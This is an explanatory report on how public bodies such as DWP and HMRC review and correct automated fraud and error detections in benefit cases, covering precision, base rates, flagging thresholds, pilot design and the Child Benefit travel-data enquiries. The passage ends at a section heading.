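# Human Review and Correction of Automated Detections in Public Service Casework

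## From an automated detection to a decision about a person

Public bodies that pay benefits or collect tax run computer checks over their records to find cases that may be wrong. A check might compare a claimant's declared earnings with payroll data, apply a limit on savings, or use past cases to estimate how likely a new request is to be fraudulent. A detection is any automated result that marks a case as possibly wrong, fraudulent or ineligible. A false positive is a detection in a case that is actually correct, and the precision of a check is the share of its detections that turn out to be right.

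According to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), fraud and error cost the UK taxpayer between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023-24. Of the 14 tools in public bodies that the auditors examined closely, 11 searched for incorrect payments that had already been made. In a benefit system, this kind of detection affects someone who is already living on the money.

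A lot has to happen between a detection and a final decision, and staff can do most of it well, badly or not at all. The process is easiest to see in the case of one claimant.

### One claim, step by step

Carol Whitby is an invented claimant of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. She has £3,500 in savings. Last spring she also received £17,500 in compensation, which she put in the same bank account. The benefit rules ignore this kind of compensation (a "disregard"), so she is entitled to all the Universal Credit she receives.

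The early steps of her case follow the *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), in which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sets out how it will use a new power to collect data from banks. The later steps broadly follow the enquiry process charted in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report on Child Benefit checks by the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC).

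DWP sends Carol's bank a notice asking for details of accounts that receive Universal Credit and, together with any linked accounts, hold more than £16,000, the most that a claimant may normally have. The bank finds £21,000. It sends back her name, date of birth and account number, confirmation that she is over the limit, and perhaps the date she went over it. The law forbids the bank to send transactions, which protects her privacy but also keeps DWP from seeing the one entry that would explain the balance. The officials who choose the criteria are the ones who could prevent the error at this point, and DWP plans to refine the criteria in a trial with a few banks, partly to reduce false positives. If the officials don't allow for cases like hers, Carol notices nothing yet, because DWP does not tell account holders each time a bank reports them.

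Next, DWP compares the bank's data with its own records. A detection made by comparing a person's record with another data source is called a match. Staff have to be sure that the account holder is the claimant, so that they don't attribute someone else's savings to the claim. A landlord who receives rent directly from DWP, or a relative who manages someone else's claim, can also meet the bank's criteria.

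Staff may then do an upfront check, in which they can clear a detection before anyone contacts the claimant or changes the payment. Under the code, DWP must consider all the relevant information it holds before it suspends a payment or changes an award based on bank data. That includes what the claimant has declared about her savings and whether a disregard is on file. If Carol reported her compensation, a caseworker who opens the file can close the matter without contacting her. If she didn't report it because she thought disregarded money didn't need reporting, the file will show no disregard, and even a careful check will send her case to the next stage. Stopping an error still takes the least effort at this point, since it requires only staff time. After this check, the claimant has to do much of the work of correcting it.

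DWP aims to act on the data promptly, for example within a month, by passing the case to the right team and trying to reach the claimant. It also undertakes to tell her what information led to the contact. Carol can then stop the error herself if the letter arrives, she understands it, and she can find the papers about her compensation. If all goes well, she loses some time and sleep. Someone who has moved house or is in hospital may not be able to correct the error.

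The public body may suspend Carol's payment at this stage, which means stopping it until it decides her case. A body can suspend payment as soon as it opens an enquiry, or it can give the claimant time to answer first. HMRC initially suspended payments immediately in its Child Benefit checks, but in 2026 it changed to giving claimants time to answer first. The official who decides whether to suspend is the last person who can prevent the error from affecting Carol's ability to pay her rent. Repaying her in full later will not undo an overdraft or a dispute with her landlord.

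If the claimant replies, a caseworker carries out a case review, examining the flagged case on its own evidence. The caseworker can confirm the award, end it or ask for more documents. This review is the human safeguard most people picture, but it depends on the claimant having sent something to review. In the Child Benefit process, HMRC ended the payments of people who did not respond.

American rules on unemployment benefit treat silence with more care. Guidance from the US Department of Labor lets a state stop payment because a claimant has not answered a letter, if the state warned her of the consequence and gave her reasonable time to reply. The state must also issue a determination that she can appeal. It may not treat her silence as proof of whatever the computer found. It cannot stop payment because of the computer's finding, or recover any money, until it has independently verified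 the "hit", gathered the facts and made a determination. Under these rules, Carol could lose her payments for failing to reply, but she would not also owe a debt unless the state had established that she had £21,000 in countable savings.

An adverse decision is one that ends or cuts a payment, creates a debt or imposes a penalty. DWP could both stop Carol's Universal Credit and demand repayment of what she received since her balance went over £16,000. The mistake can also affect other benefits. DWP may use the bank's data, along with other information it holds, to reassess a second benefit, and if it finds that a Pension Credit payment is wrong, it may notify the council that pays the same person's Housing Benefit.

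Carol can still ask for a reconsideration, in which the body that made the decision looks at it again, and after that she can appeal to a tribunal. Either could put everything right, but only if she asks. Otherwise the decision stands and DWP can pursue the debt. A correction route is any way for a body or tribunal to undo a wrong detection or decision, whether through a phone call, a reconsideration or an appeal. The one route that does not depend on Carol is a mass review, in which the body re-examines every past decision made under a faulty rule or system.

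At several of these points, Carol's case may be held up in a backlog of flagged cases waiting for a person to deal with them. If DWP has suspended her payment, she goes without it while she waits.

### Four kinds of detection

Carol's case began when a bank applied a fixed rule, and it became a match when DWP linked the result to her claim. The National Audit Office found that such combinations are common. The parts go wrong in different ways, so a caseworker who knows which kind of detection they are reviewing has a better idea where to look for the mistake.

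A data match compares two sets of records. The largest British example across public bodies is the National Fraud Initiative, in which the Cabinet Office compares payroll, pension, benefit and other records from councils, NHS bodies and many others. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* describes a match as a possible inconsistency and rules out any assumption of fraud or error until someone has investigated. Errors typically occur because records are linked wrongly, as when two people share a name and birthday, or because one database is months behind the other. Some systems deliberately link records that are only approximately the same, which finds more real cases but also links more records that belong to different people.

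A missing record is even harder to interpret than a conflicting one. The Department for Education checked more than 250,000 new apprenticeships against payroll data, which failed to confirm 7% of them, or at least 17,500. The department singled these out for further work because it did not yet know whether the cause was data mismatches or fraud and error. American officials face the same limit with Do Not Pay, a federal system for screening payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* notes that a match in the system does not itself stop a payment or necessarily mean that the recipient is ineligible.

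A fixed rule flags every case that meets a stated condition, such as savings over £16,000 or earnings over a limit. It is easy to see why it flagged a case. It typically errs by missing an exception, so the fact is true but the conclusion is false. Carol, for example, does have £21,000. Similarly, DWP receives alerts when the earnings of people on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers, appear to have risen over the threshold. Certain expenses can be deducted from earnings, so staff may have to ask about them before they know whether the carer is over the limit. In both cases, the caseworker has to ask what the figure leaves out, because checking it again would not help.

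A statistical risk score estimates how likely a case is to be wrong from its resemblance to earlier cases. DWP has used one since about 2022 on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants waiting for their first regular one. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. The typical error with such a score is to flag a legitimate case because it resembles earlier cases that were wrong. The score contains no specific allegation that the claimant could answer with a document, and if officials misjudged some of the earlier cases, the model may have learned to repeat their mistakes. Its errors can also affect some groups more than others. DWP's own fairness assessment, as quoted in Civil Service World's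 *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals.

DWP also reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample. That is a fair reason to prefer it to random selection, but it does not establish the model's precision, which could still be low if the rate in a random sample is low.

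An identity filter tests whether the person applying is who they claim to be, or whether a bank account belongs to them. Some filters compare names and account numbers, while others look at behaviour. ThreatMetrix, a commercial tool that the National Audit Office describes among its private-sector examples, checks the age of an email account, how a person uses a device, and mouse movements that suggest cutting and pasting at login. The typical error is to mistake an unusual applicant for an impostor. A genuine applicant with a new email address, a borrowed phone and a habit of pasting passwords could look odd on all of these signs.

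Organisations that use ThreatMetrix choose which flags lead to further checks and which block a transaction. If a benefit office blocked an application, a caseworker might have no claim on file to examine, and the applicant might have no decision to appeal. The US Department of Labor has told states that they must apply the ordinary standards for deciding unemployment claims when they doubt a claimant's identity, so somebody at least has to reach a decision.

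### Selecting, recommending and deciding

Systems differ in the kind of detection they make and in what the body lets them do with it. A system selects when it picks out a case for a person to look at. It recommends when it proposes an outcome, such as ending Carol's award. It decides when the outcome takes effect without a person's judgement on the case.

Common terms for automated decision-making often don't distinguish between different kinds of human involvement. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, uses "semi-ADM" (semi-automated decision-making) or "human-in-the-loop" for any algorithmic process in which a person has some input. Those terms cover both a caseworker who decides without a proposed answer and one who approves a proposed answer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission legislation, is more precise.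 It separates systems that make a decision from those that recommend one, support the person making it, prepare a preliminary assessment, or find facts, for instance by data matching. Under this guidance, only systems that make a decision always need express authority in legislation.

DWP uses its advances model to select requests for review. Requests with a high score go to an employee, who approves or declines them after looking at all the available information. The employee does not see the score. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so employees have less reason to assume that something is wrong with a request they receive. These precautions address automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

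A recommendation puts more pressure on the caseworker. If Carol's file opened with "savings over limit, end award", a caseworker who disagreed would have to override the system, meaning decide not to follow its output, and might well have to justify doing so. Agreeing might take one click. The law has its own tests for when such agreement amounts to a human decision, but the practical risk is that the caseworker will agree because it is easier.

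Some systems make decisions themselves. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* reports on an Australian investigation, published in August 2025, into automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. Automatic decisions can also favour the claimant. DWP approves some advance requests automatically and leaves the doubtful ones to staff. It seems sensible to let a system approve requests by itself but require a person for a refusal.

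Selecting cases for investigation is often the mildest use of a system. Yet the Australian drafters reasonably list the decision to begin an investigation among their examples of judgement, alongside deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person. Depending on the procedure that the body has attached to the detection, opening a case can be a formality that nobody outside the office notices, or it can stop a family's income the same day.

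### When a human makes the final decision

DWP promises that its staff will make every decision on benefit awards that follows from bank data, and it gives a similar assurance about the advances model. Many eligible people can be harmed even when such assurances are true.

Suppose a check has a precision of 40%, and the body opens 1,000 cases from it and suspends payment in all of them. A caseworker who never makes a mistake will clear 600 people, but those eligible people will have gone without their money until their cases were reviewed. Since the caseworker's decisions were already correct, helping them would have required a more precise check, a review before payment stopped, or a rule that payments continue during review.

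HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries show that the example is realistic. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open the enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 claimants whose payments it first suspended, or about 14,000 people, were eligible.

The invented caseworker also had an easy job, because everyone's evidence arrived. Real claimants miss letters, lose documents or give up. Where payment stops if a claimant doesn't reply, an official may sign each termination with nothing to weigh except the detection and the lack of a reply. The official then makes the decision in name only, because the detection and the missed deadline have already determined the outcome. If the public body counts everyone who failed to reply as ineligible, its records will also overstate how precise the check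 is.

The human decision still has value. According to DWP, when the model rates an advance request as high risk and an employee then approves it, the median delay is one day longer than for requests approved automatically. A false positive that delays a payment by a day does much less harm than one that takes away two months' income, even for someone waiting for a first payment. However, the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and because it covers only approvals, it excludes eligible people whom an employee wrongly turned down.

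## Deciding which cases to flag

Even a correct review can come too late to spare an eligible person harm, so it matters a great deal which cases officials send for review. They choose a check and, if it produces a score, the threshold above which it flags a case. Intuition is unreliable for both choices.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a benefit office pays 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong, and its system flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. The system then flags 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 correct ones, for a total of 6,500. Its precision is 1,600 divided by 6,500, or about 25%, which means that about three out of four flagged claims are correct.

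This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces a lot of detections. The share of claims that are wrong before anyone checks is called the base rate. The same system gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | True detections | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
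| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

A supplier who quotes only the 80% detection rate and the 5% false positive rate has not told the office how many of the system's detections will be right. Overall accuracy is even less useful. At the 2% base rate, the system classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so the supplier could call it nearly 95% accurate, but a system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

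In this example, catching every wrong claim would raise the system's precision only to 29%, while flagging 1% of correct claims instead of 5% would raise it to 62%. Adding exceptions to a rule, such as one for Carol's disregarded compensation, is therefore likely to improve precision more than trying to catch the wrong claims the system still misses.

### When a case is worth flagging

Low precision does not necessarily make a check a bad one. Reviewing three correct claims to find one wrong claim could be sensible if the error is large and the review is cheap and does little harm. Let B be the value of catching a wrong claim, H the harm that flagging does to an eligible person, and c the cost of a review. If p is the probability that a particular claim is wrong, flagging it has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and it costs c whatever the result. The office should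 flag the claim when

pB > (1 − p)H + c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H + c, and so

p > (H + c) / (B + H)

If B is £2,000 and c is £50, an office that ignores harm will set the threshold at 50/2,000, or 2.5%, and flag people who are 97% likely to be entitled to their money. If H is £500, the threshold rises to 550/2,500, or 22%.

The threshold applies to each case separately. The invented system's average precision of 25% is above the 22% threshold, and flagging all 6,500 cases produces a net gain, because the wrong claims it catches are worth £3.2 million, against £2.45 million of harm and £325,000 of staff time. But if 2,000 of those cases had only a 10% chance of being wrong, flagging them would lose an average of £300 per case, and leaving them out would more than double the net gain.

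The formula requires a probability of error, and a risk score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of error. Officials have to check that about 30% of the cases with that score turn out to be wrong. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every wrong claim they see. If they catch only three-quarters, the threshold in the example rises from 22% to 27.5%. An office with too few staff to review every case above the threshold would have to set it higher still.

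A body can also use different thresholds at different steps. An upfront check does the claimant almost no harm, so 2.5% might be a reasonable threshold for opening a file. Writing to the claimant or suspending payment can do harm, so the threshold for those steps has to account for H. By then, the upfront check should have given staff a better estimate of p.

### The harm to eligible people

Officials can estimate B and c at least roughly from their accounts. H, which includes the claimant's time, is much harder to value. Targeted Case Review, for example, is a DWP programme that re-examines Universal Credit claims already in payment. An agent requests evidence through the claimant's online account, usually allows two weeks for it, and then interviews the claimant by telephone (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). DWP may suspend the payments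 of people who miss the deadline. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) calls the process "unavoidably intrusive and burdensome", although it does not object to risk assessment itself.

One could put a price on those hours, but the rarer and more serious harms are harder to price. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, discusses claimants who went without benefit for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP said that 29 constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. An average harm of £500 could mean that, of 100 people, 90 each lose £50 worth of time and ten each lose £4,550. A pound is also worth more to a family with no savings than to the Treasury, so counting the two equally understates H.

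Some of the harm from reviews never appears in a case file, because eligible people close their claims to avoid a review or hear about reviews and don't claim at all. The National Audit Office notes that the Department for Work and Pensions' savings estimates allow for people it suspects closed their claims because it had started counter-fraud activity. If some of those people were eligible, the estimates count the payments they lost as savings.

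H also depends on what an office does after flagging a case, so an office that cannot improve its model could still reduce H by paying people while it reviews their claims. Officials who cannot agree on a value for H can at least work out how large it would have to be to change their decision.

### What Targeted Case Reviews find

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found 243,600 claims, or 21%, to be incorrect. The department estimated the resulting savings at £1,168 million. The National Audit Office puts spending on Targeted Case Review over the same three financial years at about £358 million. These figures give a rough cost of just over £300 per review and estimated savings of about £4,800 per incorrect claim.

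Subtracting the cost from the savings leaves £810 million, or about £890 for each of the roughly 906,000 reviews that found nothing wrong. On DWP's figures, the programme was worthwhile if those reviews did less than £890 of harm each, on average, to the claimants. The harm seems likely to be below £890 for someone who uploads a few bank statements and answers a phone call, but very unlikely to be that low for someone who loses two months' income.

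The £890 is uncertain, though, because much of the estimated saving consists of future overpayments that DWP believes it prevented, based on assumptions about how long each error would have lasted. If the true saving were half as large, the break-even harm would fall to about £250.

The press has since reported the 21% figure as a criticism. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* attributes it to research by the University of York's Administrative Fairness Lab, which questioned whether large-scale reviews put people with correct claims under needless stress. But the figure matches DWP's own published total, and it cannot have come from the Lab's interview study, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which covered only 22 claimants. So the department and its critics are apparently using the same number. Because it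 includes underpayments, the share of reviews that found an overpayment was probably below 21%.

The share of Targeted Case Reviews that found an incorrect claim fell from 32% in 2022-23 to 24% and then to 20% in 2024-25, when DWP had expected 24%. The 2024-25 share was also lower than the 24% error rate in the random sample that DWP used for its annual fraud and error statistics. DWP reasonably told the National Audit Office that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while Targeted Case Review looks for larger ones. According to DWP's equality analysis of the programme, targeting raises the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points, which implies that random selection would find errors in roughly 10% of claims.

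Staff produced all these results from cases that DWP had chosen by simple rules or at random. In 2026 DWP began testing a machine-learning model to help choose them. This may be the model for detecting and correcting errors in Universal Credit claims that the National Audit Office had already listed as in development. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, told critics that existing safeguards would apply to the trial and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP is keeping some of the selection criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system.

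A DWP spokesperson told IBTimes UK, in response to the wider criticism, that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion, that DWP staff would always make the decisions, and that the department would support vulnerable customers throughout. The promise of support at least addresses H. The other two points don't answer the concern about people with correct claims, because staff decide only after the claimant has had to prove eligibility, and the savings figure measures only what DWP gained from incorrect claims.

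Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In its answer of 22 October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. The answer is consistent with the trial, where a Targeted Case Review becomes a fraud investigation only if an agent suspects fraud and passes the case on, and with the advances model, which sends requests to an employee for review. But it gives no information about the precision of either model.

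### The American check on telephone claims

The formula counts harm to eligible people whom a system flags. The US Social Security Administration found that a check can also harm people it never flags. In April 2025 the agency began running anti-fraud software on telephone benefit claims. According to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025), the agency had said that the check might flag 70,000 of the 4.5 million telephone claims it receives each year. Flagged claimants would have to prove their identity at an office. Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days to give the software time to run.

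Less than four weeks later, the agency's head of operations recommended ending the hold. In his memo, which the Social Security Administration (2025) later released under freedom of information law, he wrote that the hold had reduced field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25% during a period of record new claims. None of the flagged cases had so far shown a high probability of fraud.

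Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) quotes internal documents that give a slightly different count: two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims, with fewer than 1% flagged. Even on the higher count, the agency checked about 55,000 claims for each probable fraud. If stopping each one had saved $100,000, the checks would still have saved less than $2 per claim. A delay of up to three days probably costs most new pensioners more than that.

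The agency dropped the hold in mid-May and kept a narrower version of the check. Its former acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, said it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, but his figure covered all direct-deposit transactions, by telephone and online. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) explains that the agency's new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers after telephone requests to change bank details failed a security measure. A spokesperson said up to 72% of the people concerned had not tried again, and called this a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate. That could be so, but genuine pensioners who gave up would produce the same statistic. If at least 28% did try again, it is hard to see how the agency could know that all 20,000 attempts were fraudulent.

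The low count on telephone claims does not prove there was little fraud to find. The software may have missed some of it, and the announcement may have persuaded fraudsters not to claim by phone. But the agency could keep any deterrent effect of the check without making everyone wait for it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work in 2021 on Smart Check, a system that it hoped would detect welfare fraud fairly. The system used 15 data points to flag social assistance applications that seemed to need further investigation, and an employee then checked them. The city reports in the Dutch public register of algorithms that it trained the system on historical data and analysed it for bias. It said it would decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

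MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later investigated what happened. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, early tests showed bias and the city revised the algorithm. When the city ran the revised version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was not fair and effective, and abandoned it.

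Amsterdam's pilot shows that developers can correct a bias in testing and still find bias when new applicants arrive, though one city's experience with one model is not enough to settle whether a fair welfare model is possible. Because the city had waited until after the pilot to decide whether to adopt Smart Check, it could stop before making the model a routine part of every application.

### What a pilot must include

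If staff review only flagged cases, they can measure precision but not how many wrong claims the system missed. The pilot therefore has to include a random sample of unflagged cases, which also gives an estimate of the base rate. DWP's control group for Universal Credit advances serves this purpose because it includes a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk.

The sample has to be large. In the invented example, the 93,500 unflagged claims include 400 wrong ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about four on average. If it found exactly four, there could easily be anywhere from about 100 to 950 missed errors in total, so the system could be catching anywhere from 63% to 94% of wrong claims. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would also burden more people whom nobody has reason to suspect. Doing as much checking as possible from existing files would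 limit the harm.

Random selection is a low standard, because few offices choose their cases at random. The pilot should also compare the new model with caseworkers' own selection or the office's existing rules. For Targeted Case Review, the model would have to do better than rules that already add about 12 percentage points. A fair test would put cases from both sources into a single queue, so that the same reviewers handled them without knowing how each one was chosen. It would compare the size of the errors as well as their number, since a model could raise the hit rate by finding more trivial mistakes.

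The pilot should report how often the system flags people in different groups and how often those flags are correct. DWP publishes both measures for its advances model. In 2024-25 the model was 2.8 times as likely to refer applicants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, yet referrals in the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The model seems to have treated something ordinary about older applicants as a sign of fraud. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, but their referrals were about equally likely to be correct. An official who looked only at how often referrals were correct would miss that eligible non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as eligible UK nationals to have a request held up for review.

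These measures have limits. DWP treats a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance, so any bias in those refusals would carry over into the figures. It could analyse only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its optional equality questions. An earlier analysis from February 2024 had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Before the pilot starts, an office that wants to measure bias has to plan how it will collect the data, and it needs enough people in each group. DWP's model appeared to be 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

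Finally, the pilot should use the same process and the same kind of staff as the rollout. Targeted Case Review began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site. That June, the Department for Work and Pensions' *TCR Update* (2022) reported an encouraging hit rate from about 180 randomly selected claims, with an average saving of about £4,000. By early 2025 the programme had around 6,000 agents, of whom about 2,600 worked for a contractor. In 2024-25 each agent completed nearly twice as many reviews a day as in the year before.

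The savings per incorrect claim held up well, but the hit rate fell by more than a third between the first year and the third. Newer staff working faster may have missed more errors, or DWP may have run out of the most obvious cases. There may also have been fewer errors to find, since the estimated overpayment rate in Universal Credit fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in the last of those years. Each cause would need a different remedy, and DWP cannot tell from the yearly totals which one applies. A small pilot would not have shown this either, unless its reviewers had the same training, deadlines and caseloads as the later agents. A body that drops one of the pilot's checks when it expands has to measure precision again.

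## Checking a match before acting on it

HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people during its enquiries, and most of them turned out to be eligible. The enquiries began with a pilot in 2024, and HMRC dropped one of the pilot's safeguards when it expanded the check in 2025. National Audit Office figures make it possible to work out which safeguards would have protected the eligible claimants.

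Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families in the UK. After HMRC approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the parent until the child is 16, so it relies on parents to report changes such as a move abroad, and some don't. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had left the country, and it had no reliable way to find them. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using records of international travel.

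### What the travel data leave out

The Home Office data come mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators send before a journey. They record an intention to travel, so a parent who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* includes the cases of a parent who had a seizure at the departure gate and a woman who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

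The data can also miss a return. In the pilot and the 2025 rollout, the Home Office searched only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed to have stayed abroad. This was a particular problem in Northern Ireland, because the land border with Ireland has no UK passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that Maria, a mother in Belfast, flew to Italy for a short break and came back through Dublin. HMRC wrote that it had no record of her return and stopped her Child Benefit. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland.

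Other errors are harder to explain. Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. Two years later HMRC told him it had no record of his return to the UK. The auditors list incorrect and misattributed travel records among the problems that emerged, and such an error may explain his case.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC understood this and designed the pilot accordingly.

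### The pilot, the rollout and the relaunch

HMRC obtained the data under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Staff removed 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under enquiry.

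Experienced compliance officers then looked up the other 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records. If they found evidence of a continuing job in the UK during or after the apparent absence, they dropped the case and HMRC kept paying. This takes some judgement, because a payment in the system might be a pension, which someone can draw while living abroad, or a salary from an international employer.

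The officers cleared 527 people in this way. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 people, suspended their payments immediately and eventually found 61% of them ineligible. HMRC took this rate as support for suspending payments at the start. But 1,411 eligible claimants went without Child Benefit while they proved where they lived, even though experienced staff had checked the payroll records first.

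HMRC planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's rate, it would also have suspended about 47,000 eligible claimants. That is under 1% of Child Benefit families, as HMRC expected, and HMRC described the effect on each as a small administrative burden. The plan, before the process was changed, therefore allowed for many wrongful suspensions.

| | Pilot, March to December 2024 | Rollout, August to October 2025 | Relaunch, from March 2026 |
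|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| Questions on first form | 14 | 73 for trips to the European Economic Area, 18 for others | 15 |
| Payment | Stops with the first letter | Stops with the first letter | Continues for at least a month |
| New enquiries | 3,656 in total | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week, later 100 |

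HMRC had intended to use tax credits staff with compliance experience for the rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, when the claimant's payments would already have stopped.

The workshop also produced the longer form. The Brexit Withdrawal Agreement entitles some people to Child Benefit after they move to a European country, and HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. The form had 73 questions and went to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, including British families back from a holiday. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received this form, but it believes they were the majority. HMRC had not tested the form or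 asked its own customer service specialists to help design it.

In the other change, which nobody planned, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun. It said it had not noticed anything wrong because the proportion of records that matched had stayed about the same. That is odd, since a longer period ought to contain more apparent absences, and the auditors do not explain it. Because of the longer search, HMRC asked parents about holidays they had taken years earlier. In some cases the child had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

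An internal audit later found that HMRC had no single senior official responsible for the exercise and had not formally assessed the risks of these decisions. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not know about the changes HMRC made after the pilot. The board's remit covers data sharing, and no rule required HMRC to report the changes. The board has since begun an annual check in which bodies must declare such changes.

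For the relaunch, HMRC restored the payroll check and added sea and rail journeys to the data. It also removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and cases in which the child was born after the absence. Claimants now have at least a month to answer before HMRC suspends payment. If it does, they have another month before it makes a decision. At first HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. It raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April 2026. When it stopped the first rollout, it had deferred more than 14,000 matches that staff had not started. At 100 a week, opening enquiries into those alone would take nearly three years, unless the new checks remove many of them.

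### Who would have kept their payments

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of the 23,794 claims in the rollout as ineligible, or 38%. In the pilot it had confirmed 2,245 of 4,183 matches, or 54%. Of the remaining rollout cases, claimants proved their eligibility in 8,829, HMRC cleared 5,327 using payroll records, and 628 were unresolved.

The most obvious harm from moving the check was to the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC stopped although its own payroll records contained the evidence to clear them. Checking everyone in advance would have prevented one wrongful suspension for every four or five people looked up. It would probably have spared claimants like Pilbrow, who works at Tesco. The temporary staff could do the work, since HMRC trained them to do a simplified version of the check within about two weeks of recognising the problem.

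The exact number is somewhat uncertain. The simplified check was less strict than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. If experienced officers had cleared the same share of matches as in the pilot, they would have spared about 3,000 people.

Even on the higher figure, the check would have helped only 38% of the eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended. Payroll records don't cover self-employed people or parents without a job, so the check cannot clear them. The other 8,829 eligible people needed a chance to answer before their payments stopped.

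Giving them that chance would have cost fairly little. The average family claims for 1.7 children, which comes to about £40 a week at 2026-27 rates. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost roughly £1.5 million, even if HMRC had recovered none of it. HMRC estimates the gross savings from the rollout at £60 million. The extra month would also have meant that eligible families received about £2.4 million on time. Immediate suspension would make more sense if most of the savings came from the first few weeks, but HMRC was looking for claims that could otherwise stay wrong for years.

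### Why fewer matches proved correct

HMRC's initial explanation for the fall from 54% to 38% is that it made eligibility easier to prove. In autumn 2025, it began letting suspended claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

The telephone can explain only part of the fall in the share of matched claimants found ineligible. Payroll records cleared 22% of the matches in the rollout, against 13% in the pilot. If HMRC had then found 61% of the remaining claimants ineligible, as it did in the pilot, the overall share would have been about 48%. On this arithmetic, the payroll check accounts for about six of the 16 percentage points, and the telephone for at most ten. The six points may be due to the looser version of the check, or the five-year search may have picked up more people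 who were living and working in the UK.

The telephone explanation does not necessarily favour the stricter process either. Some of the people who confirmed their eligibility by phone may have been living abroad. Others may have been eligible parents who would have failed to produce the right papers, in which case the pilot's 61% was too high, especially as it included people who had not replied. HMRC could find out which group is larger by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone, while continuing to pay them.

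### Why the press reported higher figures

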